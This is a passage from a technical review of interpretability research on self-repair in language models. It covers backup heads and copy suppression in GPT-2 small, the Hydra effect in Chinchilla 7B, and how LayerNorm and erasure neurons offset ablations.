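After removing the three name movers, which lowered the isolated circuit's score from 2.62 to 2.11, they also removed six of the backups one after another, which lowered it to 0.81. This shows that the backups support the answer once the name movers are gone. As in networks R and C, it can't show how much of that support was there beforehand.

### What the backups contribute on an ordinary sentence

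Gong and colleagues made the missing measurement in 2026 while testing a score for finding backups. They removed the three name movers and recorded how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, a drop of 11%. They used zero ablation and sentences of a single form, whereas Wang and colleagues had used mean ablation and 15 forms, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

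| Source | Clean run | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Remainder (MLP layers and so on) | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The remainder is the logit difference minus the contributions of all the heads. The changes come from unrounded figures, so one differs slightly from what the rounded entries would give.

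On the clean run, the name movers account for nearly all of the logit difference in favor of the right name, because the other contributions roughly cancel out. If nothing had responded to their removal, the logit difference would have fallen by 2.52, to about 0.05. It fell by only 0.28, so changes in later components offset 2.24, or 89% of the direct effect. Unchanged contributions can't produce this offset, so most of the logit difference that remains after the knockout is ablation-triggered, whether through new support for the right name or weaker suppression of it.

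The backups were already active before the knockout. Their clean contribution of +0.57 varied by only about 0.05 across four sets of prompts, so it is clearly above zero. It makes up 18% of what the name movers and backups together write on an ordinary sentence, and a third of the 1.68 that the backups write after the knockout. Wang and colleagues wrote that these heads "do not normally move" the right name to the output, and Gong and colleagues call them dormant, but both descriptions are approximate. An account of how the model answers an ordinary sentence should include the backups as minor contributors, using the 0.57 figure rather than 1.68.

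Other measurements on the clean run agree. At the last word, the eight heads give the right name 0.19 of their attention on average, compared with 0.03 for other heads. L10H6, which Gong and colleagues use as an example, gives it 0.29 but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference, compared with 0.21 after the name movers are removed. For the group as a whole, the output vectors become only about 15% longer, even though their contribution to the answer triples. The backups were therefore already writing outputs of nearly full size, and the removal mostly changed the content of those outputs.

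Some of the tripling may come from the final normalisation. Removing three heads can shrink the residual stream, and the normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which increases every remaining contribution. Gong and colleagues tested this effect on a related measure, the growth in the damage from ablating each backup. When they held the divisors at their clean values, about 81% of that growth remained, so rescaling seems to explain only a minor part.

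The eight documented backups accounted for only about half of the compensation in the table. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads changed slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. These heads include the two negative name movers, so part of the change probably came from reduced suppression of the answer. The total doesn't show how much, because some heads may have stopped opposing the answer while others started to support it.

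### Freezing the backups and removing them

Gong and colleagues also applied the freezing test to the eight backups. With the name movers removed, freezing the backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57 (±0.09), from 2.29 to about 1.72. (The backups' clean contribution is also 0.57, by coincidence.) This is direct evidence of compensation, since freezing eliminated only the backups' response to the removal. L9H0 and L9H7 have no such response, so the effect must come from the six backups in layers 10 and 11.

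Going by the table, freezing the backups cancels a rise of about 1.11 in their direct contribution, so the logit difference would have fallen by about that much if nothing else had changed. It fell by only about half that, so other components must have made up the rest. Freezing the backups is itself an intervention, and later heads can respond to it as they responded to the loss of the name movers.

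Joint ablation gives a similar picture:

| Removed | Sum of single-head losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint damage was roughly equal to the sum. The damage from removing the backups rose from 0.30 when the name movers were present to 1.02 when they were gone.

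That figure of 1.02 includes both what the backups were already doing and what they started doing after the knockout. Freezing removes only the second part, which produces a loss of 0.57. The difference of 0.45 is a rough estimate of how much their existing contribution helped the damaged model. The backups are therefore a real example of the mixed case between networks R and C.

The model still favours the right name by about 1.27 after all eleven heads are ablated. On the clean run those heads together contribute 3.09, so here too the loss is much smaller than the direct effect. Evidently, either the list of eight backups is incomplete or a large part of the offset has another source, and research on the negative name movers suggests one.

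### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that it mostly performs what they call copy suppression. Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love" because that word has already occurred. L10H7 responds to this prediction by attending back to "love" in the prompt and lowering the logit for that word, which can allow the right word, "war", to become the top prediction.

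They checked the suppression step by calculating from the head's weights what it would write if it attended to only one token. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. To check the attention step, they gave the head an input that predicted a single token. In 95.7% of cases, the head's attention score was highest for that token. They then replaced everything the head does except copy suppression with averages. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions in web text.

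On average the head improves the model's predictions, because the model can wrongly predict a word that has just occurred. But it makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. On the name task, the word that earlier components copy is the right answer. After the name movers in layer 9 write "Mary" at the last word, L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. L11H10 does the same one layer later. These two heads reduce the model's confidence but don't change its first choice.

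Removing the name movers weakens this opposition because the stream then predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and subtract less from its score. McDougall and colleagues tested this link by replacing only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with the input from a three-name sentence. The gap between the attention to "Mary" and to "John" then fell to 0.08 for L10H7 and to 0.0006 for L11H10, and a head that suppresses both names equally has no effect on the logit difference.

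This is released suppression, as in network S. Removing a suppressor alone should then improve the answer, and it did in Wang and colleagues' isolated circuit. Removing L10H7 raised the logit difference from 2.62 to 3.27, removing L11H10 instead raised it to 3.13, and removing both raised it to 4.07.

Removing both L10H7 and L11H10 gives a gain of 1.45, while the gains from removing each alone add up to only 1.16. McDougall and colleagues' explanation is that L10H7 normally lowers the prediction that L11H10 responds to, so L11H10 suppresses more when L10H7 is absent. L11H10 therefore backs up L10H7, and ablating L10H7 alone understates how strongly it opposes the answer.

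### How much of the self-repair is released suppression

To estimate the share of self-repair due to each head, McDougall and colleagues compared its direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) with its contribution afterwards (y):

share of head c = (y − x for head c) / (sum of y − x over all heads after the name movers)

L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the change in the attention heads' contributions. This measure leaves out any offset from MLP layers. The text describes ablating all three name movers, but the plot's caption mentions only those in layer 9.

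McDougall and colleagues attribute nearly all of this 39% to copy suppression, because the negative heads' preference for "Mary" disappears when they lose the name movers' input. But in the original knockout of the name movers, Wang and colleagues found that L10H7 then contributed slightly in favour of the right answer. If L10H7 had only stopped suppressing, its contribution should have been zero, so a small part of its change would count as new support.

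The 39% fits the figures from Gong and colleagues reasonably well. In their experiment, the total contribution of all the heads other than the name movers rose by about 2.28, and 39% of that is 0.89. The heads outside the documented eight rose by 1.17, which is large enough to include a release of that size. This is only a plausibility check, because the two groups used different prompts and Gong and colleagues don't list the negative heads separately.

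Copy suppression could also explain why freezing the backups caused only half the expected loss. L11H10 comes after the backups in layer 10. If they can't raise their output of "Mary", L11H10 has a weaker prediction to suppress, so it suppresses "Mary" less and makes up for part of the loss. Freezing the backups and L11H10 together would test this explanation.

### Why the backups respond

The remaining 61% of the self-repair comes largely from heads that don't oppose the answer much on the clean run but support it after the ablation. McDougall and colleagues found that when a name mover copies "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" more and the backups attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both changes, so the negative heads subtract less of the name and the backups copy more of it. Both effects raise the logit difference.

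| Head type | Attention to "Mary" when the name movers copy it | Effect of attending to "Mary" | Change after the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | More | Lowers its score | Suppresses less |
| Backup | Less | Raises its score | Copies more |

The evidence for the backups comes from the model's weights. McDougall and colleagues combined the matrix that determines what a name mover writes with the matrix that determines where a later head attends. They tested the result on 141 names to see whether copying a name would draw the later head's attention to that name or away from it. This helps explain why the backups contribute little when no heads are ablated. They can already copy names, but the name movers' output directs much of their attention elsewhere.

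It is less clear which part of the name movers' output has this effect. L10H7 is supposed to detect the part that raises the logit for "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues removed this part from the signal that the later heads receive, most of the backups' contributions hardly changed, so some other information in the name movers' output must control them. Even the negative heads depend only partly on the direction that encodes the predicted name.

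On an ordinary sentence, with the name movers intact, the negative heads already lower the right answer's score. The backups also have some effect then, but most of the support they give after the ablation is new. It is right to say that the backups "take over" from the name movers, but misleading to say this of L10H7, which helps mainly by lowering the right answer's score less than before.

### Other forms of the prompt

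The hand-off figures come from a single sentence form. Gong and colleagues tried two other wordings of the task, "After ... arrived at the ..., ... handed a ... to" and "While ... were at the ..., ... passed a ... to". The documented backups still ranked high among the heads whose importance grew after the name movers were removed. These results support the view that the same heads act as backups on other wordings, but the tests measured only the ranking, so the figures of 0.57 before removal and 1.68 after it could differ on those wordings.

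Repeating both names is a harder test, because the rule of discarding the repeated name no longer works. Wang and colleagues did this by adding a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name scored higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the wrong name scored higher in only 0.4% of cases, so adding a sentence was not in itself the problem.

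Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the full model and the isolated circuit on similar prompts:

| Times the right name occurs | Full model | Isolated circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit does better than the full model because isolating it means ablating every path outside it. On the original prompts, the only important path into the duplicate-detecting heads started at the second "John", so the circuit keeps only that path into them. On the new prompts, the heads in the isolated circuit can still detect that "John" repeats, but not that "Mary" does too. In the full model, L8H6, one of the heads that carry the signal forward, divides its attention between the two repeated names. The isolated circuit therefore solves an easier problem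 than the full model does.

Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these prompts and recovered all the heads of the original circuit, along with extra connections from the added words. Between 85% and 92% of the connections overlapped. The name movers in the full model did distribute their attention differently. Finding the same heads again doesn't show whether the backups' role changes, because a head can stay in the circuit while its contribution grows or shrinks.

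There is some reason to expect the backups' direct contributions to grow even without ablation. If the backups attend to "Mary" less because the name movers are copying it, they should attend to it more on prompts where the name movers copy it more weakly. Part of the behaviour found after the knockout would then also occur on real inputs. One could test this by comparing clean runs of the ordinary and doubled prompts to see whether the backups' direct contributions rise above 0.57 when the name movers' contributions fall.

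## Compensation between layers in Chinchilla 7B

Wang and colleagues found their backup heads in a small model on one kind of sentence, and McGrath and colleagues found a similar response in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. During work on automated ablation studies, they noticed that the network's computation changed as they ablated it. After they removed the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off. They admit that the name isn't exact, partly because the compensation is usually incomplete.

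Chinchilla 7B has 32 attention layers, each followed by an MLP layer. The prompts were 1,209 unfinished statements of fact from the Counterfact dataset, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues tracked the logit of the token that the unaltered model ranked highest, which would be "baseball" here. They subtracted the average logit over the whole vocabulary, because raising every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities.

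### Why the total effects were too small

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct effect with direct logit attribution and its total effect with resample ablation at the last token. They averaged the effects over replacement outputs from 15 other prompts. Single replacements gave noisy results, but on average they reduced the ablated layer's own contribution to about zero.

The total effects were usually smaller than the direct effects, and the two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. Suppose a layer adds 2 to the logit for "baseball", but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6. Parallel contributions that stay the same can't explain the missing 1.4, so ignoring any change in the normalisation, the contributions of later layers must have risen by 1.4 in total.

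The researchers measured every layer's direct effect on the same prompt with and without the ablation to find out which layers had changed. In one example, when they removed attention layer 18, the contribution of attention layer 20 rose substantially. The other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLP layers had less effect than before, including some that had been lowering the top token's score.

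The rise in layer 20 is evidence of a response because the two runs used the same prompt and weights and differed only in the output of layer 18. If layer 20 had been doing the same work independently, like component b in network R, its output would have been identical in both runs. The final normalisation can't explain the rise, since it would have scaled every layer's contribution by the same factor.

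Layer 20 may be responding to the loss of the information about Honus Wagner, or to the information that the replacement inserts from another prompt. McGrath and colleagues do not establish which signal in the residual stream triggers the response.

One possible explanation is that layer 20 fetched the fact that layer 18 normally supplies from the positions of "Honus Wagner". The researchers replaced layer 18's output only at the last token, so those positions kept whatever earlier layers had gathered there.

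### The compensatory effect

McGrath and colleagues add up these changes to get the compensatory effect of an ablation:

compensatory effect = sum over all later layers of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect on the clean run)

For an ablated attention layer, the sum includes the MLP layer that directly follows it. If the normalisation stays fixed, the total effect is the change in the ablated layer's own contribution plus the compensatory effect. In the example above, that is −2 + 1.4 = −0.6.

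The compensatory effect is the net change across later layers, so it can understate how strongly some of them respond. For example, if one layer's contribution rises by 1.8 after the ablation and another's falls by 0.4 because it depended on the missing output, the compensatory effect is 1.4.

For each ablated layer, the researchers fitted a straight line to the direct and compensatory effects across all 1,209 prompts. The fit was best at attention layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. On prompts where layer 23 contributed more to the top token, later layers compensated more when it was ablated, in close to a fixed proportion to its contribution.

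The slope of the line measures how much of the loss the later layers restored. The 92% of variance explained measures only how well the line fits, and it would be 100% whether a network restored exactly 10% of every loss or exactly 90%. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation there was incomplete. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that contributes 1 would lower the logit by about 0.3.

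The relationship was weak at both ends of the network. Early layers add almost nothing directly to the logit, but removing one has a large total effect because later layers depend on its output. The last layers have a direct effect, but few layers come after them to respond.

Even incomplete compensation can change which layers look important. Suppose that one layer adds 2 to the logit and later layers restore 70% of its loss, while another layer adds 1 and later layers restore 20%. Removing the larger contributor lowers the logit by 0.6, and removing the smaller one lowers it by 0.8. An automated search that ranks layers by total effect would place the smaller contributor first, even though it adds less in the clean run. McGrath and colleagues raise this problem for automated ablation, though they note that total effects still provide some information if compensation is below 100%.

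### From attention layers to erasing MLPs

The source of the compensation depends on which layer is ablated. When it is an earlier layer, changes in later attention layers play a considerably larger part. By layer 22, the MLP response predicts the compensation much better, and at layer 23 almost all of the response comes from MLPs. The order of the layers may explain part of this shift, since attention layer 20 can respond to the loss of layer 18 but not to the loss of layer 23.

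These late MLPs often lower the score of the top token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. They subtract from a token's score when an attention layer strongly promotes it and subtract less when that layer is missing, so the compensation is released suppression, as in network S.

McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92% at layer 23 to the Hydra effect, but very little of the response there comes from a later attention layer taking over, which is the narrower meaning of the term. Compensation is most predictable at this layer, and it comes mainly from MLPs that stop erasing. The 70% figure also combines the two mechanisms, so it doesn't mean that backups restore 70% of the loss.

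The researchers use two toy functions to show how different these mechanisms are. On the clean run, x equals the input u, and the output is y = x + f(x, u). They ask which functions f would leave y unchanged when x becomes zero:

erasure: f = −x

self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

| | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| f on the clean run | −u | 0 |
| f after removing x | 0 | u |
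| y on the clean run | 0 | u |
| y after removing x | 0 | u |
| Compensatory effect | u | u |

Both functions give the same compensatory effect, and if u varies between prompts, both give a perfect straight line with a slope of one. Partial versions fit a slope of 0.7 equally well, with f = −0.7x for erasure and f = 0.7u whenever x differs from u for self-repair. The 92% and the 70% are therefore consistent with either mechanism, and telling the two apart requires looking at the contribution before the ablation, as with networks C and S.

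The late MLPs fit the erasure function, since their contributions are negative on the clean run and weaken after the ablation. Attention layer 20 is closer to the self-repair function, because its contribution to the top token grows. But growth alone doesn't show that its contribution started from zero, since the backups in GPT-2 small had nonzero contributions before the ablation.

The self-repair function also switches on all at once, which is unrealistic. If x fell to half of u, f would jump to u and the output would rise to 1.5u, which is higher than before the ablation. McGrath and colleagues always replaced a layer's whole output, so their experiment doesn't show whether layer 20 switches on abruptly or responds gradually.

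### What whole layers can hide

An attention layer contains many heads, and its direct effect is the sum of theirs. Suppose one head adds 1.5 to the top token's logit and another subtracts 1, so the layer adds 0.5. If an ablation stops the second head from subtracting, the layer's contribution rises to 1.5. Measured as a whole, the layer would seem to compensate for some of the lost effect, even though the first head adds no more than before.

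This can happen in GPT-2 small, where layer 10 contains four of the documented backups and one of the negative name movers. If the name movers in layer 9 were ablated, a measurement of layer 10 as a whole would combine new support from the backups with reduced suppression from the negative name mover. MLP layers have the same problem. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M. The last MLP layer almost always supported the right token, but the neuron that did most to offset the ablation had usually been lowering that token's score beforehand.

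Removing a whole layer also hides any redundancy inside it. If two heads in the same layer copy the same fact, the ablation removes both, and the experiment can't show that either would have been enough.

The compensatory effect shows where contributions changed, but not how the changes depend on each other. If layer 20 promotes "baseball" more strongly, later MLPs may erase more of it. Ablating layer 18 while freezing layer 20 at its clean output would show how much of the answer depends on the change in layer 20. McGrath and colleagues compared direct with total effects, which amounts to freezing either every later layer or none.

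They also point out that layer 20 may replace other information that layer 18 normally passes to later layers, as well as restoring the logit. They say that distinguishing these possibilities would take more detailed experiments with several ablations at once.

### Dropout as an explanation

Compensation seems wasteful because a language model never loses a layer in ordinary use, so a mechanism that helps only after such a loss would use parameters for no benefit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout causes it, since switching off random parts of a network during training favors networks that work without them.

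Dropout can't explain the compensation in Chinchilla 7B, because its developers trained it without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the earlier hypothesis. The finding does show that compensation doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models with and without dropout and comparing how they respond to ablation.

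*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared language models trained with and without dropout and found that the models without it were more capable and easier to edit. One would expect easier editing without dropout if dropout spreads a function over more of the network. But a function can be spread out without any part of it responding to an ablation, so this result bears more on redundancy than on compensation.

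### Natural dropout

McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, might occasionally break a component. This would act as a kind of "natural dropout", and a network that could tolerate the failure would do better. The Hydra effect would then be useful during training, even if it has no use afterwards. They stress that this is a conjecture and mention another suggested cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

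Gradient descent changes the weights to lower the loss on the current text, so it doesn't directly reward preparing for a failure that hasn't happened. For natural dropout to explain the compensation, a component would have to fail first, other components would have to learn to cover for it, and they would have to keep that ability after the network recovered.

There is good evidence that components lose their functions during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens. In Pythia-160M, head L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head L5H9 continued sequences such as days of the week, but lost this behaviour towards the end of training as L11H0 showed more of it. The models' performance on the tasks stayed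 broadly stable while other heads replaced the ones that had changed.

Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may contribute to this stability, but they didn't test it. Replacement during training can happen through weight changes over many steps, whereas the Hydra effect happens within a single forward pass, with the weights fixed. L11H0 may have taken over because L5H9 failed, or L5H9 may have lost its role because L11H0 had made it unnecessary. Only the first explanation fits natural dropout. One could test this by ablating a head at a checkpoint saved shortly before it lost its function, and checking whether its eventual replacement responded in the same forward pass.

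More recent work suggests that some heads that appear to fail have instead changed roles. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads through the training of three models with about a billion active parameters each. The early and final circuits overlapped by only about a third (heads in both circuits divided by heads in either). Some of the early heads came to attend mainly to the first token, and ablating them as a group indicated that they had stopped contributing to the task. Others became duplicate-token heads and remained important, because finding a token's earlier occurrence is a step in induction. A head can therefore lose its old attention pattern without creating a deficit that the network needs to repair.

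### Compensation as a by-product

Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but came to suspect that at least some self-repair is a side effect of other mechanisms. Ahmad and colleagues, who see self-repair as released opposition, found the coupling behind it in both base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, provide evidence for a mechanism that could have this side effect. In five of seven families of open models, they found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. The average cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers wrote was about −0.2, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and −1 means they point in opposite directions. MLPs seemed to do most of the correcting.

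The correction grew when the researchers amplified the earlier layer's output and shrank when they reduced it. When they removed that output entirely, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially in the earlier layers. If the next layer had only stopped opposing the earlier one, the opposition would have fallen to zero, so this reversal suggests that it also added some new support. Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal puts the model in an unusual state and that a separate self-repair mechanism may be responsible.

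In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21%, and then strengthened. Patrawala and colleagues propose that layers write several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, although they didn't test this directly. If they are right, training could favour this correction because it helps on ordinary text, and some compensation would follow even if no component ever failed during training.

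This explanation can't cover every case. The corrections are strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, while the erasure in Chinchilla 7B is strongest in late MLPs. GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern at all, yet GPT-2 small has both backup heads and copy suppression. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link the pattern's absence to GPT-2's use of dropout.

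## Self-repair on ordinary text in Pythia and other models

The experiments on GPT-2 small and Chinchilla 7B each used one kind of prompt, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers of Chinchilla 7B. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* was the first study to remove single attention heads and measure the response on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of The Pile, the model's training data. They repeated the experiment on other models, including GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium, two smaller Pythia models and Llama-7B.

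At each position they recorded the logit of the actual next token, relative to the average logit. They then resample-ablated the head, replacing its output with its output on another text from the same collection, and calculated self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect.

An output from an unrelated text usually adds almost nothing to the right token's logit, so the ablation changes the direct effect by roughly its original value with the sign reversed. Self-repair can also be negative. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and the logit falls by 0.7 after the ablation, self-repair is −0.7 − (−0.5) = −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components did worse without the head's output. Like the compensatory effect, self-repair is a net measure, so breakage can hide some repair.

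Most heads contribute noticeably to the right answer on only a few tokens. On the rest, the direct effect is close to zero and there is little to repair, so an average over all tokens would be mostly noise. For most measurements, Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was highest, about 20,000 out of a million. These results cover only the tokens where each head most strongly supports the right answer, and other components probably support it there too.

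### Incomplete and erratic repair

In every model, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. On average, ablating one of these heads lowered the correct token's logit, but by less than the head's direct effect. The proportion of the direct effect that was restored varied so much between heads that Rushing and Nanda rejected any simple rule, such as that models restore 70% of the loss of every late head.

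The results varied even more between tokens. For four heads in Pythia-410M, they plotted the direct effect against the change in the logit on 5,000 individual tokens. Two heads showed clear self-repair on average, but with a very wide spread. For the other two, the direct effect hardly predicted the change in the logit at all. One of these, L20H14, often had a large direct effect, which suggests that the rest of the model sometimes made up for nearly all of its loss.

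On some tokens the model overcorrected. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it raises the logit by 0.1, self-repair is 0.6, more than the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda had expected cleaner results from single heads than McGrath and colleagues got from whole layers, but the relationship was still noisy.

This is hard to reconcile with dedicated backups. One would expect a backup to restore a similar share of the lost effect whenever its primary was active, and not to add more than the primary had contributed. The pattern looks more like several processes that an ablation disturbs in different ways. It doesn't rule out specialised backups on particular tasks, and the backup name movers in GPT-2 small responded consistently across prompts of the same form. Some of the variation may also come from the choice of replacement outputs, since Rushing and Nanda describe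 using a single replacement, whereas McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15.

Another result suggested that self-repair can occur without a backup component. In the Pythia models, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Some of these last-layer heads still showed self-repair.

### How the final normalisation offsets an ablation

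The final normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the residual stream's numbers and divides the results by their standard deviation, which is proportional to the length of the mean-subtracted vector. Llama models use a variant called RMSNorm, which has the same effect here. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, and the smaller divisor then scales up every remaining contribution.

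For example, let the head write h = (5, 2) and everything else in the model write r = (3, 4). To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model divides their sum by its length, and that the first number of the result is the correct token's logit.

| | Clean run | h removed | h removed, divisor fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream | (8, 6) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Divisor | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Contribution of h | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
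| Contribution of r | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Logit | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The direct effect of h is 0.5, but removing h lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3. The vector r stays at (3, 4) when h is removed, and its contribution doubles only because the divisor halves. With the divisor held fixed, removing h lowers the logit by the full 0.5.

For a head with nothing after it except the normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive the general rule, where S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it:

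change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × clean logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In the example, this gives (2 − 1) × 0.8 + 2 × (−0.5) = −0.2. The existing logit grows, and so does the effect of losing the head. The logit's growth usually matters more in practice, because a token's whole logit tends to be much larger than one head's share of it.

The same mechanism can overcorrect. If h = (2, 5) and r = (4, 3), the logit is 0.6 on the clean run, with h contributing 0.2 of that, but it rises to 0.8 without h. Rushing and Nanda saw this in Pythia-160M, where zeroing the output of a last-layer head could raise the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect on it was positive.

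The divisor changes much less in a real model than in these examples, but the logits are larger. If the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02, a gap of 10 between two tokens' logits widens by 0.2. Rushing and Nanda consider a direct effect above 1 large for a single head, so 0.2 is a sizeable offset.

They ablated L11H2 in Pythia-160M to check how often the divisor shrinks. On the 2% of tokens where the head had the highest direct effect, the divisor shrank in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They tentatively suggest that a head strongly supporting the right token writes in much the same direction as other components, so removing its output shortens the residual stream vector. A replacement from another text is unlikely to point in that direction, so it doesn't restore the length.

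This kind of self-repair doesn't require any other component to have the head's function or change its output, so it is neither redundancy nor a backup. The smaller divisor magnifies every remaining contribution equally, including those that support wrong answers. Recalculating each component's contribution with the new divisor could therefore make every other component look like a backup. Rushing and Nanda avoid this by measuring direct effects with the clean run's divisor, and suggest fixing the normalisation during ablations and avoiding zero ablation.

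### How much the normalisation explains

Rushing and Nanda separated the mechanisms by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, then attributing any remaining self-repair to the final normalisation. This remainder averaged about 30% of the ablated head's direct effect across many layers.

They also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is different from a share of the head's direct effect. Suppose a head's direct effect is 1 and self-repair totals 0.6, with 0.3 coming from the normalisation. The normalisation then offsets 30% of the direct effect but accounts for 50% of the self-repair.

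The 30% figure also depends on how they averaged. Dividing by the direct effect gave extreme values on some tokens, so they set negative percentages to 0 and percentages above 100 to 100. An average of 30% could mean that the normalisation offset 30% of the loss on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the others. They present the figure as evidence that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

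*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports the view that the effect is large. It compares direct logit attribution, which treats LayerNorm's divisor as fixed, with the measured direct effects of heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages from The Pile. On average, the two differed by about 49% of the measured effect, but they didn't differ in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. The 49% includes errors in both directions, so it isn't an estimate of repair. Ablating heads in the version without LayerNorm would show how much self-repair remains when this mechanism can't operate.

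Two studies from 2026 checked whether the normalisation could explain their results. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how much the effect of ablating each one grew after they removed the name movers. They scored the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. When they fixed every LayerNorm divisor in the model at its clean value, the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

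Fixing the divisors lowered the backups' average growth from 0.076 to 0.062, while the average for the other heads fell further, from −0.001 to −0.030. The changing divisors had therefore inflated the scores of heads that weren't backups and made the real backups harder to identify. The drop for the backups can't be compared with the 30%, because the score uses the square of an effect's size, and magnifying an effect by 10% raises its square by 21%.

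Ahmad and colleagues examined one neuron in each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, as the models judged whether statements were true or false. They altered one or two neurons that carried the verdict and measured how much a later neuron's contribution changed. Renormalisation could explain at most 4.5% of that change, and in half of the twelve cases it would have changed the contribution in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5, for example, the later neuron went from lowering the right answer's margin by about 2.9 to raising it by more than 4. Renormalisation can't cause this, because it divides by a positive number, which never changes a contribution's sign.

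The 4.5% covers only the rescaling of what the neuron contributed before the intervention, but the changed divisor also rescales whatever the neuron adds afterwards. At the strongest intervention in Llama-3, correcting for this lowers the neuron's contribution on true statements from about 0.17 to 0.14, a difference of only about a tenth of the total change.

| Study | Intervention | What the figure measures | Result |
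|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Replace one head's output on ordinary text | Offset from the final normalisation, relative to the head's direct effect | About 30% |
| Gong and colleagues | Zero three name movers in GPT-2 small | How well a ranking separates the backups from other heads | 0.941, rising to 0.983 with divisors fixed |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swap the values of verdict neurons | Share of one later neuron's change due to rescaling | At most 4.5% |

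The interventions also differ in how they affect the stream's length. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with its value on the opposite statement, or pushed it further in that direction. These changes don't generally shorten the stream and can lengthen it. They accept that deletion tends to shorten it and say their result doesn't carry over to deletion experiments.

Even under the same intervention, the normalisation could explain much of the total offset but little of any one component's response. If S/S′ is 1.02, a logit that is 10 above the average grows by 0.2, but a component's contribution of 0.5 to that logit grows by only 0.01. If that contribution rises to 1.5 after an ablation, nearly all of the rise must have another cause.

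### Anti-erasure neurons

Late MLP layers in Chinchilla 7B lower the top token's score, but lower it less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda traced this mechanism to individual neurons, which they call erasure neurons. A neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. If that vector lowers the right token's score, the neuron can offset an ablation by becoming less active. They call this anti-erasure, and it is the same mechanism as the released suppression in network S.

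They found these neurons by ablating L10H11 in Pythia-160M and keeping the 2% of tokens on which the last MLP layer offset the loss most. For each of these tokens, they picked the neuron whose contribution rose most. Before the ablation, that neuron had usually been lowering the right token's score. This selection may exaggerate the pattern because it favours neurons that started unusually low.

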